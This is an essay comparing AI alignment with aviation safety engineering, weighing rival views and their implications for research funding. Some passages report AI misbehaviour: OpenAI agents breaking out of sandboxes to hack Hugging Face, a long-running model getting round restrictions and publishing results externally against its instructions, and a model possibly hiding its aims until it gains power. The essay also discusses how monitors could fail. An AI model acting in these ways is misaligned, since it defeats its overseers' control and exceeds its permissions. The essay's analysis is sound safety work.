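# AI Alignment Compared with Earlier Safety Engineering, and What the Comparison Means for Research Funding

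## The comparison and what depends on it

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety engineering is the older discipline of finding, estimating and reducing the risks of harm from technical systems. Researchers have disagreed for at least ten years about how closely alignment resembles it. Some expect engineers to make AI safe much as they made aircraft safe, by building systems, watching how they fail, repairing them and improving the next ones. Critics reply that this approach worked for aircraft under conditions that advanced AI does not meet.

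If companies will solve alignment as part of making products that sell, governments and charities have little reason to fund the work. Otherwise, the present effort may be much too small.

### The terms

Suppose someone sends a robot to the shop for paperclips and tells it to be as quick as possible. A robot that took the order literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. This example of misalignment comes from an essay on AI as "normal technology" from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The problem arises because the order left out things the owner took for granted. The owner means no harm, which separates misalignment from misuse, where a person sets out to do damage with an AI. The robot's motors also work, which separates it from accidents in the narrow sense, where a machine does not work as its designers planned. OpenAI's *How we think about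 safety and alignment* uses a wider definition that also includes conflicts with "relevant human values". The narrower meaning suits a comparison with engineering better, since engineers also judge a machine by whether it does what they built it for.

Safety engineers ask what could make a car's brakes fail, such as a leaking hose. They estimate how often hoses leak and what a leak would do at speed. Then they split the system into two hydraulic circuits, so that if one leaks, the driver can still brake with the other. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has borrowed this idea of layered protection and names aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving vehicles as its models. It uses safeguards in training, monitoring and information security, so that all of them would have to fail before an incident could happen.

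An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, usually before release. For example, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards applied to a colleague's work. The two best models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard for an employee. Both papers measured ability, while other evaluations measure tendencies, such as whether a model that cannot finish a job honestly will fake the result.

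Iterative deployment means releasing a system in stages and using what goes wrong at each stage to make the next one safer. A bank does this when it gives a new phone app to one customer in a hundred, fixes what those customers complain about, and then offers it to everybody. OpenAI did much the same in 2026 with a model for very long tasks, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff used the model on a limited scale and saw failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then let limited use resume.

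### Where AI stands in late 2026

A few years ago, AI models answered questions that people typed. The leading models now also work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the model plans, runs programs, checks the results and continues, in some cases for days or weeks.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by how long the tasks they can do take skilled people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times people on each task, fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is one half. This length measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives about two seconds for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and about three hours for GPT-5. *AI Can Now Finish a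 Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. It added longer tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

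AI now does a good part of that research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic used, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. METR has since estimated that AI may be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do best where a computer can check the answer and worse where the work calls for judgement. The same article reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

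In comparing AI with older technologies, how fast it improves matters as much as how capable it is. An airliner stays in service for decades, so investigators have time to learn its faults. New AI models replace the leading ones within months, and each generation does more of the work of building the next.

### The car with no brakes

In February 2016 Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, posted a half-joking note there about the fear of an AI apocalypse. He thought such a disaster was extremely unlikely, and a few decades away if it could happen at all. He said it would take a series of stupid engineering mistakes and no regard for safety, like building a car without safety belts and with "a 1000 HP engine that you can't turn off and no brakes".

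Any mechanic can see that a car has no brakes, and no competent firm would sell such a car. If a dangerous AI is like that, the danger comes from negligence, and ordinary professional care will deal with it. LeCun made the same point more bluntly in a question-and-answer session on Quora. City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* reported his view that people would have to be "very stupid" to let AI become a threat to human existence, whereas others had claimed that they would have to be "very smart" to prevent it.

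Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to the Facebook post within days. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) saw no disagreement about timing, because people who worried about AI had also been saying that the danger was decades away. He disagreed with LeCun about what the danger was. LeCun's post described an AI "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable", but Muehlhauser knew of nobody who feared malevolence. He said the worry was about convergent instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any final aim and can lead an AI to harm people.

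Muehlhauser supported this with a passage from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell describes a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system will often set the other *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, because doing so does not hurt the objective and may improve it slightly. In the paperclip errand, the objective depends only on the time taken. The owner also cares about speed on the road, money paid at the till and the safety of pedestrians, but the builder left these out of the objective. The quickest possible trip therefore sets speed to its maximum and payment to zero, even though no one has removed a safeguard.

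This answers the charge of stupidity well, since it shows how competent people with good intentions could build something harmful. It does not answer the engineering half of LeCun's case. Carmakers also overlooked things that mattered, and found many of them through tests and crashes. Russell's mechanism does not show that AI developers would not do the same. The reason to doubt that they would comes at the end of the passage, where Russell says that a highly capable system connected to the world's infrastructure could have "an irreversible impact on humanity". Carmakers can learn from a crash because people remain to study the wreck and recall other cars, which might not be possible after an AI failure of that kind.

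LeCun and Muehlhauser agreed that the risk was remote, and that point has held up worst. Ten years later, the risk no longer looks comfortably remote even to the companies that build AI. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged slower development in September 2026, though they differed on how to achieve this.

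### The main camps

LeCun still represents those who see AI safety as a complicated but ordinary engineering problem, though in a later interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he compared it to the turbojet instead of the car. The normal-technology camp, whose founding statement is the Knight Institute's essay, regards AI as a tool that people can keep under control while its effects spread over decades. OpenAI represents developers who expect AI to improve continuously and therefore use each deployed system to learn how to make the next one safe. A fourth camp, whose best-known member is Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that a misaligned superhuman AI could hide its aims until nobody could stop it, which would leave no second attempt. Others, including Anthropic, want the option of slowing development so that alignment research can catch up.

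A company can belong to more than one of these camps. The camps disagree about different things, so they often fail to address each other's arguments.

### Three separate questions

A person who calls AI safety "just engineering" may mean that the problem is a familiar one, that known methods will solve it, or that industry will pay for the solution. Each of these needs its own evidence:

- Is alignment the same kind of problem as making aircraft or drugs safe?
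- Would the methods that made aircraft and drugs safe also work on AI?
- Should society raise and allocate the money for alignment as it did for aircraft and drug safety?

Someone can accept the methods of earlier safety engineering and still think AI safety research gets far too little money, since methods that work can be expensive, as clinical trials are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the shared view of more than 100 contributors from companies, universities, governments and civil society. The contributors borrow from older fields. They organise research around defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that one failure alone does not cause harm), and they want trials of AI's effects on mental health to widen step by step, as clinical trials do. They also think that existing methods could have prevented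 many recent incidents. Yet Singapore called the meeting behind the document to drive public and private investment in safety research, so that it keeps pace with what AI can do.

OpenAI takes its layered defences from aerospace and nuclear power, but it also says that alignment methods must keep working when models become more intelligent than the people in charge of them. Aircraft designers never faced that requirement, because aircraft cannot outthink their inspectors. OpenAI also warns that findings from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. A developer can therefore consider the problem new in an important respect and still use the old tools on it, with less confidence in the result.

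Calling AI a normal technology doesn't settle the budget either. The Knight Institute's essay takes that view and concludes that the main defences belong outside the model. For example, an AI that writes a fraudulent email has no information about whether the message is for marketing or theft, so email filters, browser protections and staff training have to provide most of the protection. According to the essay, the same sort of defence should also protect against misaligned AI. Somebody who accepts this might spend a great deal on AI safety but put most of it into securing banks, hospitals and power grids, and less into changing how models behave. The essay also recommends that governments make reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy, which requires research money of its own.

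Pessimism about the methods does not automatically support a larger budget either. A funder needs to know how much the next million dollars would reduce the risk, which depends on both how bad the outcome could be and whether anyone has a promising way to spend the money. Someone who believes no existing line of research will work may prefer a halt in AI development to a bigger research programme.

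Some research cannot go faster, however much funding it receives. Anthropic believes the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, partly so that alignment research can keep up, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Inside a company, the scarce resource may be computing power. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. The company calls that figure conservative because it classified work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally.

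## The case for treating alignment as ordinary engineering

Defenders of ordinary engineering seldom write their argument out in steps. At its strongest, it has four premises:

1. Failures show themselves early, while they are small enough to survive and repair.
2. Tests resemble use, so a system that passes them will behave in much the same way afterwards.
3. Each system is only somewhat stronger than the last, so what engineers learned from one still applies to the next.
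4. Buyers and regulators punish unsafe products, so companies that neglect safety lose money.

Suppose an AI bookkeeper invents receipts to make the accounts balance. A realistic trial at one small firm will reveal the fault, and the developer can correct it at little cost. The developer will do so because customers would otherwise leave, and the correction will still help next year if the new bookkeeper works similarly. When all this holds, developers can repair faults as they appear and don't have to solve alignment in advance.

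The best-known defenders rely on different premises, and some of their reasons conflict.

### LeCun's turbojet

LeCun thinks people who call AI unsafe can picture its failures but not the engineering that would prevent them. In the TIME interview, he compared their fear to imagining that a company in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without a test flight and hope it didn't blow up. No company would do that, and airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for an engine to explode, but few people could follow the thermodynamics needed to explain how engineers made turbojets reliable. LeCun has also dismissed the idea of solving alignment by a deadline. He wrote on Twitter that nobody "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets, because engineers make them reliable by refining them continually.

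The comparison depends mainly on being able to test systems realistically and survive their failures. An engine can run at full power on a test stand, and if it explodes there, no passengers die. LeCun told TIME that engineers had not even begun to solve the problem, since nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people. He proposes building objectives into the system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. He compares choosing those objectives to writing laws for people.

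More recently, LeCun has added the argument that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so a superhuman AI could not suddenly appear and rule over people. He made this argument in Seoul in October 2026, where he also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets, according to Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24. He also expects people to stay in charge of systems that are better than they are at solving problems. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares this relationship to a professor directing PhD students.

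This view was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun had "zero concerns" about the incident. LeCun said the agents had done what OpenAI asked of them, but their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) were leaky and badly designed. He called such incidents "totally preventable".

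The break-in fits LeCun's argument in some ways. The failure came early, the damage was survivable, and security engineers already understand leaky sandboxes. It fits less well with his remark to the BBC, reported by Verdict, that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it". OpenAI built the sandboxes and either did not realise that they leaked or did not act on it. LeCun says that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If so, a method for preventing such accidents exists, but the companies that need it most are not using it well.

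### OpenAI's series of systems

In making its case, OpenAI assumes that each system is only somewhat stronger than the last. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do intellectual work as well as a person, to arrive in a single leap. But in its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI describes the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

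A developer who expects AI to advance in a sudden leap can only practice for it by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they need. OpenAI gives this as its reason for holding back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. If a developer instead expects progress through a series of systems, it has reason to release each one and learn from it, which is the thinking behind iterative deployment.

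Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, took part in the discussions about GPT-2 and rejects this account of them. He said that OpenAI released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, and that none of the caution came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). If he is right, GPT-2 was an early case of iterative deployment, and OpenAI was wrong to present it as the alternative to that approach.

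Brundage worried mainly about the burden of proof. He read the statement as treating concerns as alarmist unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise telling developers to "just keep shipping". His objection does not dispute that progress is gradual, but it does show that OpenAI cannot derive a release policy from that premise. If progress is gradual, developers can apply lessons from the present system to the next, but that does not settle how much evidence they should need before releasing either. Aircraft also improved gradually, and regulators still require manufacturers to prove that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers.

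Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from earlier ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, accepts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will improve without any sudden break. But the group remarks that the face of Everest has no sudden breaks either, and nobody would want to ski down it. OpenAI's argument requires progress to be slow as well as continuous, because developers need time to notice a failure, understand it and repair it before the next system is much stronger.

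OpenAI's forecast makes that harder to assume. The company expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and it thinks the world afterwards will probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. It also allows for systems too risky to release normally. It might confine them to secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools that an AI has developed while keeping the AI in-house. These measures reduce the danger, but they also limit how much a developer can learn from ordinary use.

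### Barak on the missing moment

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, reaches a similar view by a different argument. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he argues against a plan that appeals to some researchers, which is to first build an AI that is expert at AI research, then have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful AI to the world.

Barak does not expect a pause in which to carry out the middle step. AI improves unevenly, and many companies in many countries deploy it as it improves. People may recognise AGI only in retrospect, as economists do with recessions. By the time anyone has a superhuman safety researcher, AI agents will already be doing work in which mistakes can cause great harm.

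Barak also doubts that there is a single brilliant insight for such a researcher to find. He compares AI safety to computer security, which depends on many layers of protection and on equipment that must already be in place. An AI that discovers software flaws is of little help if manufacturers can't send secure updates to people's devices. Known remedies also spread slowly. In 1996, researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method of checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

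All this makes safety look like steady engineering work that can start now. Barak also expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so the methods researchers develop and test on today's models should remain useful.

LeCun disagrees with this. In LeCun and Manyika, he says the field needs a few conceptual breakthroughs before it reaches advanced machine intelligence, and he is working on a different basic design. If he is right, AI may take longer to become dangerous, but much of what developers learn from today's chatbots and agents may not apply to whatever replaces them. If Barak is right, those lessons will carry over, but developers will have less time to use them. Expecting both more time and lessons that carry over requires a separate argument.

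Barak also argues that people could survive a serious failure, because the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea, with its present weapons, might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. A misaligned superintelligence would likewise face other superintelligences, and as long as those used for defence had more computing power, it could do massive harm but not destroy humanity.

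The AI Futures Project replies that this works only if the defending systems are aligned. In the group's scenario, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other instead. Barak's argument does show that alignment need not succeed every time, but it still has to succeed for most of the powerful systems. If developers all train their models in similar ways, the same fault could appear in all of them.

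Barak disagrees with the other optimists about the market. Barak accepts that customers will pay more for safety as they use AI for more important work, but argues that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves. In aviation, for example, everybody involved had a strong interest in safety, and modern airlines have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. But deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall by a factor of about a hundred, halving every seven and a half years. Barak thinks AI might advance in a single decade by the equivalent of going from bicycles to spaceships.

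AI is also harder to measure than an aircraft landing, which is either safe or not, because a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. So although Barak regards alignment as engineering, he concludes that it "will not be solved on its own". That conclusion matters more for research funding than whether alignment is called engineering, because companies might do the right kind of work too late.

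### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely most on the argument that failures appear early and that buyers and regulators punish them. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from people adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but products and adoption take longer because people have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little productivity from electric generators for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, until owners redesigned entire plants around production lines.

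Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that Epic, a medical software company, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody could know when a prediction would be useful. The failure supports part of the engineering argument, because users discovered it and could learn from it, but it damages another part, because the tests had not resembled use.

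On this view, slow adoption filters out systems that perform badly, because organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot sent to get paperclips takes its order too literally, its owner shuts it down, and no one puts it in charge of a factory.

Gradual promotion catches an AI that is clumsy in small jobs, but a system might get through by behaving well until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch deception, and that defences outside the model would limit the damage. These are reasonable suggestions, but they make safety in this case depend on how well the detection methods work rather than on gradual promotion.

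Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of AI. To cause a catastrophe, an AI needs power as well as ability, and they would rather restrict its power than try to guarantee its good intentions. They borrow several ways of doing this from other fields. Auditors can check a system before and during use, monitors can alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers can stop it automatically. Under the rule of "least privilege", from computer security, a system gets access only to what its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI, and that businesses will want this supervision because a poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

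Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence that careless companies do worse in the market from self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved faster, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety was part of the cause, which is plausible, but a few companies in one industry are weak evidence for a general rule. They also give the counterexample of social media companies, which neglected safety and kept growing, partly because it is hard to show that a particular product caused a particular harm. Some alignment failures would be as visible as a car crash, but others, such as an AI quietly slanting the research it does for its developer, might leave no evidence for a customer or regulator to act on.

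### Judging by the technologies that became safe

When TIME published LeCun's remarks about turbojets, its editors added a note that the trial and error that made flying so safe had resulted in thousands of passenger deaths. LeCun's conclusion about aircraft still holds, since flying did become safe, but the "decades of fine tuning" included failures with passengers on board as well as on the test stand.

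Critics object more generally to arguments from past success, such as the one LeCun made in a public debate on AI. He listed warnings that now look foolish: Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church feared the printing press, and some people believed that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. If people usually exaggerate the dangers of new technology, the argument goes, they are probably exaggerating the dangers of AI.

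The critics call this survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that came through some selection. Writing, printing and trains are on LeCun's list because they turned out to be safe. One could also list warnings that turned out to be right, such as those about passenger airships and several pesticides. LeCun's examples show that people exaggerate the dangers of technologies that later prove safe. Applying this to AI assumes that AI will prove safe, which is the point in dispute.

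The turbojet is a weak example for a similar reason. Engineers succeeded in making it safe, so anyone who starts with it will find that engineering works. A fairer test would start with technologies when they were new and record how many became safe, how long that took and how many people died first.

Airlines stopped using airships and governments banned some of the pesticides, so a defender of the ordinary-engineering view could cite both as cases where people found out that a technology was dangerous and gave it up. This is a good argument about past technologies, but it can't show that AI failures will be survivable, because nobody would be left to record a technology that killed everyone. Evidence that AI failures will be survivable has to come from AI itself.

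### Does AI spread slowly?

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest ones determine how quickly it spreads. A hospital may spend years choosing and installing a sepsis tool, but the group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People can use a chatbot without a committee or an installation, so they start before their institutions have a policy. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun recalls similarly fast adoption at an earlier stage of AI, when practically every speech recognition system on mobile phones was using a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing the benefit.

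Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures count anyone who uses AI, however little. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The objection is fair for the economy as a whole but weaker for governments, armed forces and above all AI companies, the users the AI Futures Project considers most important. AI companies know how to use their own models and need nobody's permission. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research is an example of very fast adoption where it most affects the speed of progress.

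Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider that decisive, because they think the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against their view, because it involved agents that OpenAI meant to keep in sandboxes, and the harm did not depend on any customer adopting anything.

The engineering argument predicts that careless systems will fail early, while failures are still survivable. In 2025 an update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". According to the AI Futures Project, the company had instructed Grok to avoid political correctness without checking whether it would take this too literally. The company briefly withdrew Grok and then restored it, and millions of people continued to ask it factual questions. The failure fits the prediction but is awkward for the argument, because the company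 did little testing beforehand and faced little punishment afterwards.

The two sides partly agree on control. The AI Futures Project also wants audits and monitoring, and expects them to work while AI is about as capable as people, but doubts they will work on much more capable AI. The group compares the problem to espionage. The CIA has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies, however good its computer security is. An organisation that relies on very capable AI would likewise have to know whose side the AI was on, which is a question of alignment. How far restrictions on power can replace alignment therefore depends on how capable AI becomes.

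### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor think people already perform near the limit of what is possible in many areas, because chance decides much of the outcome and no amount of intelligence can remove it. They named forecasting as one such area and made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people worked in teams with simple tools.

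The AI Futures Project agreed that forecasting has a limit but saw no reason why that limit should be the human level. An observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get. Researchers then identified "superforecasters", a small group who did much better, and later found ways to combine forecasts that did better still.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots in several seasons since 2024. The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, about 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals still did better as individuals.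 Four of them ranked above every bot, and they took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

Other results favour AI slightly more. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The same article reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI level with superforecasters in July. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, compares tournaments like the Cup to exhibition matches and considers them weaker evidence than head-to-head tests.

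Taken literally, the prediction still stands, because AI has matched trained people but not clearly surpassed them. The Metaculus questions cover much more than geopolitics, however, so they test the prediction only roughly. The bots should now level off if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, and keep improving if the AI Futures Project is right. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that the bots would overtake the professionals by mid-2027. The change between spring and summer was too small to support either view.

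The prediction is about accuracy, but control also depends on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are faster but think this matters in only a few kinds of work. De Neufville's experience suggests that it matters more widely. An AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take de Neufville a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A supervisor who forecasts as well as the AI could still check only a small part of its output.

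## Learning from accidents, in aviation and in AI

Defenders of ordinary engineering expect failures to appear while people can still repair them. Repair requires someone to find the cause, identify which other machines have the same fault and get their owners to fix it. Aviation does this unusually thoroughly, which makes it a demanding standard for AI companies.

### How aviation learns

Airliners carry recorders that log their movements, engine readings and cockpit sounds. After an accident, investigators who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer collect the recordings and the wreckage, and publish a finding about the cause. A regulator can then order every owner of that type of aircraft to inspect or change it. Pilots and air traffic controllers also report near-misses in confidence, so the industry can learn from mistakes that hurt nobody.

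In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the binding rules. Because the agencies are separate, the NTSB is free to criticise the FAA. Its investigators work closely with manufacturers, who know the machines best, but lead the investigations themselves. When an engine failed on a Ryanair flight over Greece in July 2026, the Greek authorities handed the investigation to the NTSB. The board invited the FAA, Boeing and GE Aerospace into working groups led by its staff, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026).

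Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, soon told investors that a foreign object seemed to have damaged the engine. The NTSB's chair rebuked him in a letter, quoted in WSVN's *A jet engine fan blade cut into a plane*, because international rules forbid participants in an open investigation from discussing possible causes publicly. American law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide things from it.

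Confidential reporting grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Washington and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's. In 1976, NASA began collecting reports of such mistakes for the whole industry. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintended violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days.

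### The fan blades of the CFM56-7B

The CFM56-7B engine powers Boeing's 737 Next Generation airliners. Its fan has 24 titanium blades. The root of each blade, called the dovetail, slides into a slot in a rotating disk.

In August 2016, a Southwest Airlines 737 was climbing after take-off from New Orleans when a blade broke off in its left engine. The fragments wrecked the engine's inlet, and a large piece of the inlet made a hole in the side of the cabin. The cabin lost pressure, but the pilots landed safely in Florida and none of the 104 people on board was hurt.

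The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* attributes the break to a fatigue crack in the blade's dovetail. The blade had completed 38,152 cycles, a cycle being roughly one flight, and six other blades in the same engine also had cracks. The titanium met its specification. CFM, the manufacturer, reanalyzed the dovetail and found that it was under more stress in service than the designers had predicted. Mechanics had checked the blades by eye whenever they lubricated them, but this crack had grown underneath a coating, where they might not see it. CFM therefore introduced two better tests. From November 2016, workshops used electric currents to find cracks at or near the surface during overhauls, and from March 2017, mechanics could use ultrasound with the engine still on the wing.

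CFM had found the fault and a way to detect it, but the FAA required the inspections only after another blade broke. In April 2018, a blade on a second Southwest 737 failed after 32,636 cycles. Debris knocked out a cabin window, and a passenger died. The crack in that blade had probably started before the engine's overhaul in October 2012, when an older test missed it, according to the NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019).

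The FAA then ordered inspections across the fleet and tightened them as CFM learned more. It first cut the interval between inspections from 3,000 cycles to 1,600. In December 2018, in *Airworthiness Directives; CFM International S.A. Turbofan Engines* (2018), it also moved the first inspection from 20,000 cycles to 17,000. Any blade already past 20,000 cycles needed an inspection before flying again. By January 2020, inspectors had found 19 more cracked blades, which averaged about 33,000 cycles, about twice the age at which blades now get their first inspection.

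The FAA estimated that an inspection would cost $170 per engine, or about $632,000 for all 3,716 engines on American aircraft. The cost was low because investigators had already done the difficult work of finding out where and when to look.

The 2018 accident also exposed a weakness in the engine's cover. Before the engine entered service, CFM had broken a blade at the top of the fan to see whether the casing would contain it. In the accident, the blade struck the bottom of the casing, close to a fitting that carried the force into the cover, which broke apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have predicted this from the earlier tests, and recommended a redesign. The FAA ordered stronger parts in 2025 and gave airlines until July 2028, more than ten years after the passenger's death, to fit them, according to Boston 25 News' *Broken engine parts shattered the Ryanair plane window* (2026).

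The Ryanair failure in July 2026 involved the same type of engine. A blade broke, a window shattered, and a passenger went partly through the opening before others pulled him back. Mechanics had tested the blades with ultrasound 253 cycles earlier and found nothing. The airline had not yet fitted the stronger parts. The NTSB has not determined the cause. This may be a different fault, since the marks on the metal suggest larger and faster loads than in an ordinary fatigue crack, and investigators found bird remains in the engine.

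Three weeks after the accident, the FAA proposed better ultrasound inspections that would cover more of each blade. De Vries (2026) explains in *The FAA Wants to Look Deeper Into the 737NG's Fan Blades* that the agency said it had no information linking the new failure to the known fault. CFM had been preparing the new instructions anyway.

This record is impressive and also rather slow. Investigators found a hidden flaw, and their findings helped inspectors identify 19 cracked blades. But the inspections became compulsory only after a death, and the repair is still incomplete ten years after the first failure. Some of this delay is tolerable in aviation because the engine has hardly changed since regulators approved it in 1996, so a lesson from 2018 still applies to engines flying in 2026.

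### The accident record

Repairs like these have helped make fatal accidents very rare. Between 2021 and 2025, airlines had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, according to IATA (2026), their trade association. In 2023, Boeing found that fatal accidents had fallen by nearly 80% over the previous 20 years, as FlightGlobal (2023) reported. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents*, which covers the years since 1959, also describes a steady fall in the rate while traffic grew.

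Figures for single years are much less reliable. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, counted 10 fatal accidents in 2024 and 4 in 2025, a fall from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures (*Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*). IATA counted 7 in 2024 and 8 in 2025. Both organisations found that more people died in 2025, because a few crashes killed a large number of people.

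The figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from accident investigation. Airbus credits new generations of aircraft and continual small improvements, some of which came from investigations and some from ordinary technical progress. IATA evidently thinks investigations matter, since it has complained that late reports hold back further improvement (AVweb, *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*).

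### OpenAI's long-running model

The closest AI equivalent of a fan-blade repair may be the one OpenAI described in July 2026, for the long-running model it had paused access to. When earlier models met a restriction, they had usually stopped and gone back to the user. This one often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around the restriction. In one case it published its results outside the company, though its instructions allowed only an internal post.

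OpenAI's safeguards missed some of this behaviour because they checked each action separately, and a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI turned these failures into evaluations. It also trained the model to remember its instructions, because it had found that its models became worse at this as a session went on, and built a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions and can halt the session until the user has looked at it.

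OpenAI tested the monitor by putting the model back into a few of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

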